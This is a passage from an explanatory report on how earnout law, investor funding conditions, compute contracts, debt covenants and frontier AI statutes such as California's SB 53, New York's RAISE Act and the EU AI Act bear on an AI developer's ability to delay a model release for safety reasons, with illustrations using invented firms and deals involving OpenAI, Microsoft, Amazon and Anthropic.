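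J&J promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the regulatory milestones, but did not promise that the robots would reach the market. The contract measured those efforts against J&J's usual practice for "priority" devices of similar commercial potential at a similar stage.

J&J later decided that iPlatform would not be viable in a commercially reasonable time and effectively shelved it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (2026). Monarch stayed on sale but missed its deadlines, and J&J paid none of the $2.35 billion. Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of Auris's former shareholders. After a ten-day trial, the Court of Chancery awarded them more than $1 billion in September 2024. Bloomberg Government's *J&J’s Earnout Appeal Turns on Gaps in $3 Billion Robot Deal* (2025) reports that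 the court found J&J had "almost immediately" broken its promise to prioritize approval of the main product.

J&J appealed, and on 12 January 2026 it lost on most points. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the word "priority" meant J&J could not rank the milestones lower whenever profitability, competition or another business concern favored doing so. The court also upheld a finding of fraud based on a statement by J&J's chief executive.

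J&J won on one milestone, which the contract tied to a relatively quick type of FDA clearance for devices shown to be substantially equivalent to existing ones. The FDA closed that pathway for iPlatform's first use in general surgery and required a more demanding review. The trial judge had used the implied covenant to make J&J pursue the harder route. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the FDA had publicly signalled a change of policy and the contract had placed the risk of regulatory developments on Auris's shareholders. *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*, by Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, reports that the trial judge had attributed $300 million of the damages to this milestone. The final judgment came to about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis.

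The case suggests that a developer can stop a release for safety reasons much more easily if it has promised efforts instead of a date. J&J was liable because it had not worked towards the milestones in the way it had promised, and missing them was not in itself a breach. If Tarn had promised commercially reasonable efforts to launch by 30 June, it could defend a delay by showing that it normally repairs serious faults before a launch. This defence would be weaker if Tarn had released earlier models with similar test results, because Calder could cite those launches as Tarn's usual practice. Tarn would also need to keep its safety reasons separate from business ones. A danger to water supplies is not a business concern, but it would help Calder if the committee's minutes also mentioned weak demand for the model.

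If Tarn had promised a fixed date, the ruling on the implied covenant would hurt it. The Supreme Court refuses to use the covenant to add protections that the parties could easily have written into the contract, and they could have written a safety exception in one sentence.

The Auris case is a poor guide to whether a judge would order a launch. The award was for money, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether specific performance was available, because the argument for returning that claim to the trial court appeared only in a footnote. Even if a judge had ordered J&J to continue with iPlatform, surgeons could not have used it on patients until the FDA cleared it. American AI developers do not need comparable approval, so a judge who ordered a launch might remove the last check before the public could use the model.

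The parties' positions also differed. J&J had the money and was accused of delaying the product, whereas an AI company's funder would be demanding speed. The courts found that J&J had put its commercial interests ahead of its promise, so they did not decide how to treat a company that delayed a product to protect the public.

### Whether Microsoft could release a model that OpenAI has stopped

A partner with a licence and a copy of the model may not need a court order to release it. The best-known example of such rights is in Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI, which the companies have changed twice since October 2025.

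Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019. Under the earlier terms, Microsoft's licence did not cover *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which OpenAI had described as a system able to do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a human. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Observers saw this as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The power could have served as a crude safety measure, since OpenAI could have withheld its most capable systems from its largest funder. But it depended on a disputed definition and would not have covered a dangerous model that fell short of AGI.

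OpenAI gave up that control in October 2025, when new terms required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032. They included models developed after AGI, "subject to appropriate safety guardrails", according to PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure partnership with new governance framework*. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential development methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. These rights covered models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use, but not model weights, which came under Microsoft's other rights.

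Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI could now release open-weight models, which anyone can download, if the models met certain capability criteria. A contract with a partner can therefore restrict releases as well as encourage them.

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft (2026) explained that OpenAI's products will ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, unless Microsoft cannot support the necessary capabilities and chooses not to. This does not oblige OpenAI to launch anything by a particular date. Microsoft also kept its 27% stake, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

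None of these announcements settles whether Microsoft could sell a model that OpenAI had stopped. Microsoft's best argument is that its licence covers OpenAI's "models and products", and neither company's summary limits the licence to released ones. The October terms also gave Microsoft some rights over internal models. OpenAI could reply that a right to use confidential research is different from a right to sell the result, and that the guardrails must have some effect. But the summaries do not explain who sets the guardrails, and the April announcement does not mention them.

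The outcome of the dispute would depend on the exact wording of the licence. OpenAI's safety committee can halt OpenAI's own release, but its decision would bind Microsoft only if the licence made Microsoft's rights depend on that decision. If the licence allowed Microsoft to sell unreleased models, a court would have no contractual ground to stop the sales.

Microsoft would also need the weights in usable form, and OpenAI makes that harder by requiring several people to approve access to unreleased weights. Microsoft would have commercial reasons to hold back too, since a disaster caused by an OpenAI model would harm its customers and reduce the value of its stake. These reasons make a unilateral release unlikely, but Microsoft still tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before a joint safety board had approved it.

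### When the law overrides a launch date

A court will not order a company to break the law and generally will not award damages against it for refusing. If a new law makes a promised act illegal after the parties have signed, the duty to perform it ends. If the act is illegal only for a time, the duty is usually suspended for that time. A company cannot normally use this defence if the illegality is its own fault.

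Tarn would therefore do better to prove that a June launch would have been illegal than that it would have been dangerous. Frontier AI laws help Tarn somewhat, but most regulate how developers manage risk and do not ban particular models.

#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to write, publish and "comply with" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring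 more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A fall in share value does not count as property damage, so an investor could not use the statute to argue that a delayed launch is a catastrophe.

The duty to comply with the framework matters most for Calder's clause. SB 53 does not require state approval for a release, but the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. If Tarn's framework barred the release of a model with this test result, launching on 30 June would violate California law, and Tarn could ask the judge not to enforce the clause.

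Calder would reply that SB 53 does not invalidate contracts and punishes a breach of the framework only with a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can seek. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. Judges weigh the public interest behind a statute against the interest in enforcing contracts, and a small penalty makes the public interest look less important. This argument is untested. A judge would probably refuse to order a violation but might be more willing to award damages, especially if Tarn knew about the conflict when it signed.

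If Tarn expected to owe Calder $400 million for waiting and the state a $1 million penalty for launching, launching would cost it far less. SB 53 gives a legal argument to a board that wants to refuse, but it does little to deter a board that wants to go ahead.

SB 53's definition of "deploy" also affects partners such as Microsoft. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The developer's framework would therefore apply when it gives a cloud company a usable copy to sell, but not when it gives the company a copy for testing. If the cloud company later sold the test copy without permission, the framework might not bind the cloud company, because SB 53 places these duties on the company that trained the model.

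SB 53 also makes it harder to hide an unapproved release. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not adopt or enforce a contract that prevents these employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the statute, to the attorney general or a federal authority. They can also report anonymously within the company, which must normally share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An investor's confidentiality clause could not lawfully stop Tarn's testers from making these reports. But the legislature removed contractors from this protection, and outside contractors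 may do some of the testing.

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body. If the Defense Department were Tarn's customer and its contract required delivery on 30 June, Tarn might be unable to rely on SB 53 at all. The exemption does not cover contracts with private investors such as Calder.

#### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to SB 53. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly version of the amending bill, requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe "in detail" how they handle each risk-management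 task. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the original limits were $10 million and $30 million.

Only the state can enforce these duties, because the act creates no private right to sue. Someone who feared that a model would be used in an attack could not sue under the act to stop its release. Tarn could still raise the act as a defence if Calder sued, since a defence does not require a right to sue.

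The act also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. A contract that required an unregistered company to launch there in January 2027 would require an illegal act, although the company could solve this by registering. In the statement, a private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a listed company must name only owners of 50% or more. OpenAI would therefore have to name Microsoft for as long as OpenAI remains private. Anthropic has been listed since 19 November 2026, so it could leave out a cloud partner with a large minority stake.

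New York is preparing to enforce the act. Its attorney general announced a dedicated unit on 17 November 2026, and a new state office has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The companies have been cautious about promising more than the law requires. At a New York City Council hearing, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not promise to automatically block a model that failed independent safety tests, 張 (2026) reported in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*.

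#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce their systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

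The Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million, more than the $400 million Tarn would owe Calder.

The accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to releasing a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. If a signatory determined that the risks were unacceptable and released the model anyway, the Commission could use that determination as evidence against it.

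European law gives Tarn its best argument against a launch in Europe, but not necessarily against one elsewhere. Calder's clause does not specify where the model must be available. Calder could argue that Tarn should have launched in the United States and waited until September to launch in Europe, and a judge might agree that this would have satisfied the clause.

#### Federal law and other states

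張 reported that the United States had no general federal law on private AI systems as of 4 November 2026. Members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate frontier AI, but none of the late-2026 proposals is law, so a company cannot use them as a defence to a contract. If a statute let a federal regulator block a model, Tarn could show the judge the regulator's order instead of having to argue about the meaning of its own framework.

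Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But federal policy could weaken the state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order did not repeal SB 53, but the statute does not apply where federal law overrides it. If a court or Congress removed the duty to comply with a framework, Tarn could no longer use that duty as a defence against a contract it had already signed.

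### Whether a developer can weaken its own limits

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let each developer write the rules it must follow. A developer could therefore satisfy an investor by weakening its framework before a launch and then complying with the weaker version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, shows how valid this objection is.

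The framework's rule against deploying a model with unacceptable risk gives OpenAI a legal reason to refuse a launch when it could not otherwise justify the refusal to an investor. OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Stopping a release for safety reasons when tests are incomplete could therefore be consistent with its established practice.

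But the rule protects a chief executive who wants to delay a release much more than it restrains one who wants to launch, because the framework sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. If its leadership judged a model's risk acceptable and wrote down a plausible justification, the attorney general would struggle to prove a violation.

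OpenAI can also change the rule. Its executive leadership can propose an update, and its legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for EU compliance, "for oversight". The text does not require their approval. OpenAI must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, the same period that SB 53 allows, so the public might learn of a weaker rule only after a launch. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI still had to comply with the published version in the meantime, but SB 53 does not settle the point.

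Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, considers the framework OpenAI designated under SB 53 a "watered-down" version of the company's Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework would stop further development of a model once it reached critical capabilities in certain areas, until adequate safeguards were in place. It also provides for outside evaluations, whereas the SB 53 framework says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The SB 53 framework covers mainly models that OpenAI has released externally. The critics include staff of Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53 under its earlier name, Encode Justice, so they have an interest in how companies apply the law. Their comparison still matters, because breaking a promise that appears in the Preparedness Framework but not in the SB 53 framework may carry no penalty.

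OpenAI (2026) maintains that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. That is a reasonable explanation for having two documents, since a company might make fewer voluntary promises if it faced penalties for breaking them. SB 53 still limits this arrangement by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. OpenAI could therefore still face a penalty if it told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it.

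An investor could try to use a developer's freedom to change its framework. Calder might add a term requiring Tarn to remove any internal obstacle to a launch, and then argue that the framework is one. If Tarn agreed to that term, it would have trouble claiming that its own rules made the launch illegal, because it had promised to change them. It would still have to publish a justification for the change, and it could not lawfully invent a safety reason when the real reason was the contract. If Tarn instead signed the contract first and tightened its framework afterwards, Calder would argue that Tarn had made the launch illegal to escape the deadline. Tarn's defence would be strongest if it had published a clear rule against dangerous releases before signing and had applied it to earlier models.

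## How conditional investments, computing contracts and debt make delay costly

A judge would probably refuse to order Tarn to release a dangerous model. Calder can still make waiting expensive by promising money on a condition that Tarn cannot meet while the safety stop lasts.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised money on conditional terms. No public document shows that either company must release a particular model to receive a payment. The known conditions concern corporate structure, computing capacity, revenue and stock market listings, but some important terms are still secret.

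### Conditions on money for OpenAI

A donor can simply stop giving. Elon Musk was one of the main early donors to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015. In late 2017 the founders discussed adding a for-profit company, and Musk wanted majority ownership, control of the board and the job of chief executive. According to OpenAI, he withheld funding during the talks, and another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries and running costs. The other founders rejected Musk's terms. He left the board in February 2018 and dropped his plans for further large donations. OpenAI and Musk have since fought in court, so neither is a neutral source.

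Musk wanted control of OpenAI, not the release of a model, and as a donor he had no legal claim to either. But his departure made OpenAI more dependent on investors. In a 2025 letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had created a for-profit arm in 2019 because donations could never have covered its computing costs. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

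Later investors made their funding conditional on OpenAI changing its corporate structure. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, and the investors could reportedly ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. SoftBank announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025. OpenAI confirmed in its letter that the investments it had secured were "conditioned on near-term structure changes", but it gave no amounts and did not name SoftBank. OpenAI was defending the restructuring at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize these conditions.

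These conditions affected who would control OpenAI's releases, even though they did not mention any model. OpenAI's original plan, announced in December 2024, would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. The board abandoned that part in May 2025, with the SoftBank deadline less than eight months away. The $20 billion at stake still gave OpenAI a strong reason to finish the restructuring on time. OpenAI completed it in October with the non-profit still in control, and SoftBank paid the rest of the money.

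#### Amazon's $35 billion

Most of Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI depends on undisclosed conditions. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on 27 February, announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon. Amazon planned to pay $15 billion first and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met".

GeekWire, a technology news site, found in Amazon's regulatory filings that Amazon can buy the remaining shares at any time. It must buy them if OpenAI lists on the stock market, or within five business days of a "Mandatory Funding Event". Amazon redacted the definition of that event, so outsiders cannot rule out that a product launch would count as one.

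Shortly before Amazon and OpenAI signed their deal, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relayed a report that the $35 billion might depend on a stock market listing or on OpenAI reaching AGI. Sam Altman later told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop when it reaches AGI. GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause, but Altman's answer does not rule out a payment that begins at AGI. An AGI milestone might depend on how a system performs in tests, in which case OpenAI could meet it without releasing anything.

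If the secret event were a launch, stopping it for safety reasons would at first only delay Amazon's payment. OpenAI would lose the money if the stop lasted until 31 December 2028, when Amazon's obligation to pay expires, or if another redacted term ended that obligation sooner.

Amazon and OpenAI can each ask a court to make the other carry out their investment agreement (specific performance), and damages cannot exceed the unpaid part of Amazon's commitment. The agreement's public obligations concern paying for shares. Amazon could use this right to demand a model only if OpenAI had promised one in the same agreement.

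Amazon's obligation also ends if the two companies' Joint Collaboration Agreement ends. As part of their wider partnership, OpenAI and Amazon are building a service that lets AI agents remember earlier work, which OpenAI planned to launch within months. OpenAI is also developing customized models for Amazon's products. If the collaboration agreement set delivery dates and let Amazon leave when OpenAI missed one, a safety stop could cost OpenAI the whole $35 billion. The agreement is not public, so nobody outside the companies knows whether it has such terms, but delivery dates would fit more naturally in an agreement about joint products than in a contract to buy shares.

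#### Nvidia's offer and its replacement

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, made the investment in its first offer to OpenAI conditional on data centre construction. NVIDIA (2025) announced on 22 September that it intended to invest up to $100 billion "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". The companies planned to deploy enough chips to draw at least ten gigawatts of electrical power. OpenAI could have withheld a finished model and still received the money by installing chips on schedule.

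The two companies had signed only a letter of intent, which sets out a plan but usually does not oblige anyone to carry it out. Nvidia's finance chief said in December that the companies still had no final agreement, Fortune (2025) reported. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February that the $100 billion was "never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026).

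eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) reports that the companies replaced the plan later that month with a $30 billion purchase of shares. The Standard had reported that Nvidia and SoftBank each planned to invest $30 billion in three instalments during 2026. Neither investor is known to have made its payments conditional on a release, but the full terms are not public. OpenAI lost the prospect of $70 billion although it had not delayed any model for safety reasons, so launching on time does not guarantee that a developer will keep this kind of funding.

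### Conditions on money for Anthropic

Anthropic had to publish many of its financing contracts when it applied to list its shares, so outsiders know more about its terms. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in April 2026 and promised up to $15 billion more. Amazon pays this additional money in $5 billion tranches as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones under the companies' commercial agreements. A safety stop would not affect these payments as long as Anthropic kept adding capacity.

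Google's agreement is more sensitive to delay. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a deal signed in March and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on certain conditions, which Anthropic could request until December 2030. Fortune had earlier reported the conditional part as $30 billion. Anthropic's access to the additional money depends on conditions in certain computing contracts with other companies and on its revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the part that depends on revenue if Anthropic misses a target. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets.

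A postponed launch could make Anthropic miss a revenue target, but the twelve-month period limits the effect. A two-month delay removes at most two months of the new model's sales from the total, and customers can keep paying for older models during the delay. Outsiders cannot calculate how long Anthropic could delay a launch without missing a target, because it redacted the targets. It also redacted the units of capacity that trigger Amazon's payments, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

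Rijo notes that American securities rules let a company redact contract terms only if it treats them as private or confidential and they are not material, meaning they are not important to investors. Anthropic would have trouble arguing that a deadline for releasing its next model was immaterial, so the redacted terms are unlikely to include one. This reasoning is weaker for the Amazon–OpenAI deal, because an OpenAI launch date matters much less to Amazon's shareholders than an Anthropic launch date does to Anthropic's.

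Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 removed the conditions on some of its financing. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing, leaving $10 billion of its financing conditional. The chip maker AMD had promised up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and deployed its chips, and it paid half of that at the listing. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this $12.5 billion no longer depends on any condition. Google and AMD cannot withhold it in a dispute over a later release.

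### Compute commitments

Anthropic's computing bills are much larger than any of these tranches. Its agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Amazon or Google, it must generally pay the difference. The table shows the largest commitments that Zinner found in the prospectus.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can reduce or end it |
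|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | About $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | After an unremedied serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
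| Google and others (further capacity on Google's chips) | $125–150 billion, estimated | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | The amount varies with delivery, deployment and price |

SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, competes with Anthropic and can also cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore lose this capacity even if it released every model on time.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put the company's total compute commitments at up to $750 billion, including chip leases. The final prospectus raised that to roughly $900 billion, far more than the $145 billion in the three agreements that InterCapital counted. Anthropic does not owe all of this unconditionally, because the contracts have different exit rights. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026.

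OpenAI is still private, so less is known about its contracts. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts its computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030. A company presentation from July 2026 forecast $856 billion in spending on computing and infrastructure by 2030. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) compares this with the target of about $600 billion that OpenAI gave investors in February. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of spending, and a forecast includes purchases that OpenAI could still cancel. OpenAI's published figures do not show how much it would owe if it stopped buying.

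As in Tarn's case, a delay leaves these bills unchanged but reduces the revenue available to pay them. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic warned investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. If a competitor released a better model during a safety stop, Anthropic's customers could switch while its bills stayed the same.

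During a safety stop, Anthropic could still use the computing capacity intended for the delayed model to develop the next one or to test the safeguards. Kahn reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, and only $2.4 billion on serving customers. It would still lose revenue from the delay, but it would get some value from computing power it had to pay for anyway.

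### Loans and leases for chips

Covenants usually concern the borrower's finances, not its products. The lender has no say over a launch date, but a delay can leave the borrower too short of cash to comply. After a breach, the lender can demand early repayment, and it can often charge more interest or refuse further loans. It can also waive the breach, usually in return for a fee or stricter terms.

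Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom, a chip designer, shows how this could happen. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of computing capacity, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Broadcom will lend up to $42 billion towards the rent, none of it in cash. Rijo explains that Anthropic can cover a quarterly payment by giving Broadcom a *note*, a written promise to pay later.

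The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. In five years, a $1 billion debt would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

Anthropic also warned that certain payment or performance defaults could make a large part of its lease obligations due at once and limit its use of the Broadcom loan to pay them. A company that missed a payment because it was short of cash could then owe much more immediately, with less credit to cover it. A missed launch is not among the reported triggers, so a safety stop would trigger these terms only if it led to a missed payment or another breach of the lease.

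Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had agreed with Google and Broadcom to use several gigawatts of new computing capacity from 2027. According to a Broadcom filing reported by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's use of this capacity depends on its continued commercial performance. The effect of this condition is harder to assess. If the contract measures performance by total revenue, Anthropic could probably delay one model and still meet the condition, as long as its other models sold well. If Broadcom has more discretion to judge performance, it could threaten to withhold capacity when Anthropic begins to lose customers because of a delay.

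#### What lenders could seize

Outside lenders have also paid for chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up only to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, and then cover much of what the lenders are still owed.

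The loans are secured by the equipment, and the lenders have no reported claim on Anthropic's shares or model weights. Even after a default, they could not release a model or replace the directors who had blocked its release. They could take away the chips Anthropic needed to run the model, which would make a later launch harder, but under the classification in the Tarn example this is pressure rather than compulsion.

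Broadcom has a mixed interest in Anthropic's release dates. It supports $30 billion of the $34.5 billion debt, and has since taken on more obligations. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) announced a second financing in October, in which Broadcom supports the value of the equipment for the lenders with first claim on it. Broadcom wants Anthropic to earn enough to pay its rent, so it might prefer an early launch. But it would lose heavily from a default, so if Anthropic struggled to pay, Broadcom would have good reason to give it more time. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

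OpenAI's loan covenants are not public. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and that it plans to raise more debt. Lenders often ask companies that are losing money for stricter terms, such as a minimum cash balance. Such a covenant would give a lender more influence during a long delay.

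### The cost of a delay

Suppose that Holm, another invented company, postpones a launch by *d* days. Each day costs it *r*, the profit it would have made from the new model. As before, fixed computing bills do not count. An investor has promised Holm a tranche that lapses if the launch is more than *g* days late, where *g* is a grace period. Replacing the tranche would cost *F*. The total cost of the delay is:

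- *r* × *d*, if *d* is no more than *g*
- *r* × *d* + *F*, if *d* is more than *g*

Each day of delay costs Holm $20 million, and Holm needs 60 days to repair its safeguards, but the grace period is only 30 days. To replace the $5 billion tranche at short notice, Holm would have to sell shares worth $6 billion, so *F* is $1 billion. The delay costs $1.2 billion in daily losses (60 × $20 million) plus $1 billion for the lost tranche, a total of $2.2 billion. With a deadline extension clause, Holm would keep the tranche and the delay would cost $1.2 billion.

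A delay of 30 days costs Holm $600 million, while a delay of 31 days costs $1.62 billion because Holm also loses the tranche. The 31st day therefore costs 51 times as much as the day before it, and each later day costs $20 million again. Holm's managers have the strongest reason to shorten the review just before the grace period ends, even if the engineers have found no new evidence that the model is safe.

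Holm could compare the cost of the delay with the harm the repairs might prevent. If an attack using the model would cause $50 billion of damage, a delay that costs $2.2 billion is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of the attack by more than 4.4 percentage points. With the extension clause, the threshold falls to 2.4 points. But Holm might have to pay for only $5 billion of the damage. A board that considered only the company's finances would then want a reduction of more than 44 points, or 24 with the clause. Directors of a PBC can lawfully count the rest of the damage too.

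*r* is hard to estimate. If customers buy the model two months later, Holm loses little more than the interest on the delayed revenue, but if they sign long contracts with a competitor, Holm may keep losing profit well after the launch.

#### Whether the cash would last

A company can run out of money during a delay even if the delay is worth its cost. Whether Holm runs out depends partly on its fixed computing bills, since it has to pay them. Suppose Holm has $3 billion in cash and a net outflow of $40 million a day while it withholds the model. Its cash would last 75 days. It would have $600 million left after a 60-day delay, but a 90-day delay would use $3.6 billion, so it would need at least $600 million in new money.

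Holm could still be in trouble after a 60-day delay. Once the model was on sale and earning $20 million a day, Holm's net outflow would fall to $20 million a day, and its remaining $600 million would last another 30 days. If the investor's deadline had been suspended and the $5 billion had arrived at launch, Holm would have enough cash for 280 days. Losing a tranche is therefore much more dangerous for a company that is already short of cash.

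Anthropic is not close to this position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand before the listing and $3.9 billion in positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. The listing and the private sale brought in about $117 billion more after fees. Together, these sums are about three and a half times the commitments due in the twelve months after September. The listing made it much easier for Anthropic to refuse a funder who wanted a faster release, although its obligations extend many years beyond that period.

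OpenAI has less financial room for delay. According to Radar Digital, it told The Wall Street Journal that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to use another $40 billion in 2027. If all of the $130 billion is available to spend, it would last almost three years at the 2026 rate of about $123 million a day, so a safety delay of 60 or 90 days would not exhaust it.

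The forecast for 2027 assumes that OpenAI's revenue will triple to about $105 billion. If revenue reached only $70 billion and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would use $75 billion of cash that year, and $130 billion would last about 21 months at that rate. A late model could contribute to such a shortfall, but so could a model that sells badly. People familiar with OpenAI's operations attributed part of its slow growth in late 2026 to the commercial performance of GPT-6.2, released that November.

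Dina reports that OpenAI was also struggling to close a $20 billion funding round in early December and had given investors more time to decide. An investor who has not signed can wait to see whether the next model comes out before committing money. A clause extending the deadline would not help OpenAI with such an investor, because they have no contract.

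## Replacing the people who decide: OpenAI in November 2023

Withholding money makes a decision more expensive, but the same people still make it. In November 2023, OpenAI's investors wanted to replace the people making the decisions. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting the investors. Although none of them had a vote that could reinstate him, he returned within four days.

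Much of the evidence about those days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission and Microsoft of helping it do so. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. The case made private messages and sworn testimony public, but GeekWire cautions that the exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

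### The board's powers and the investors' rights

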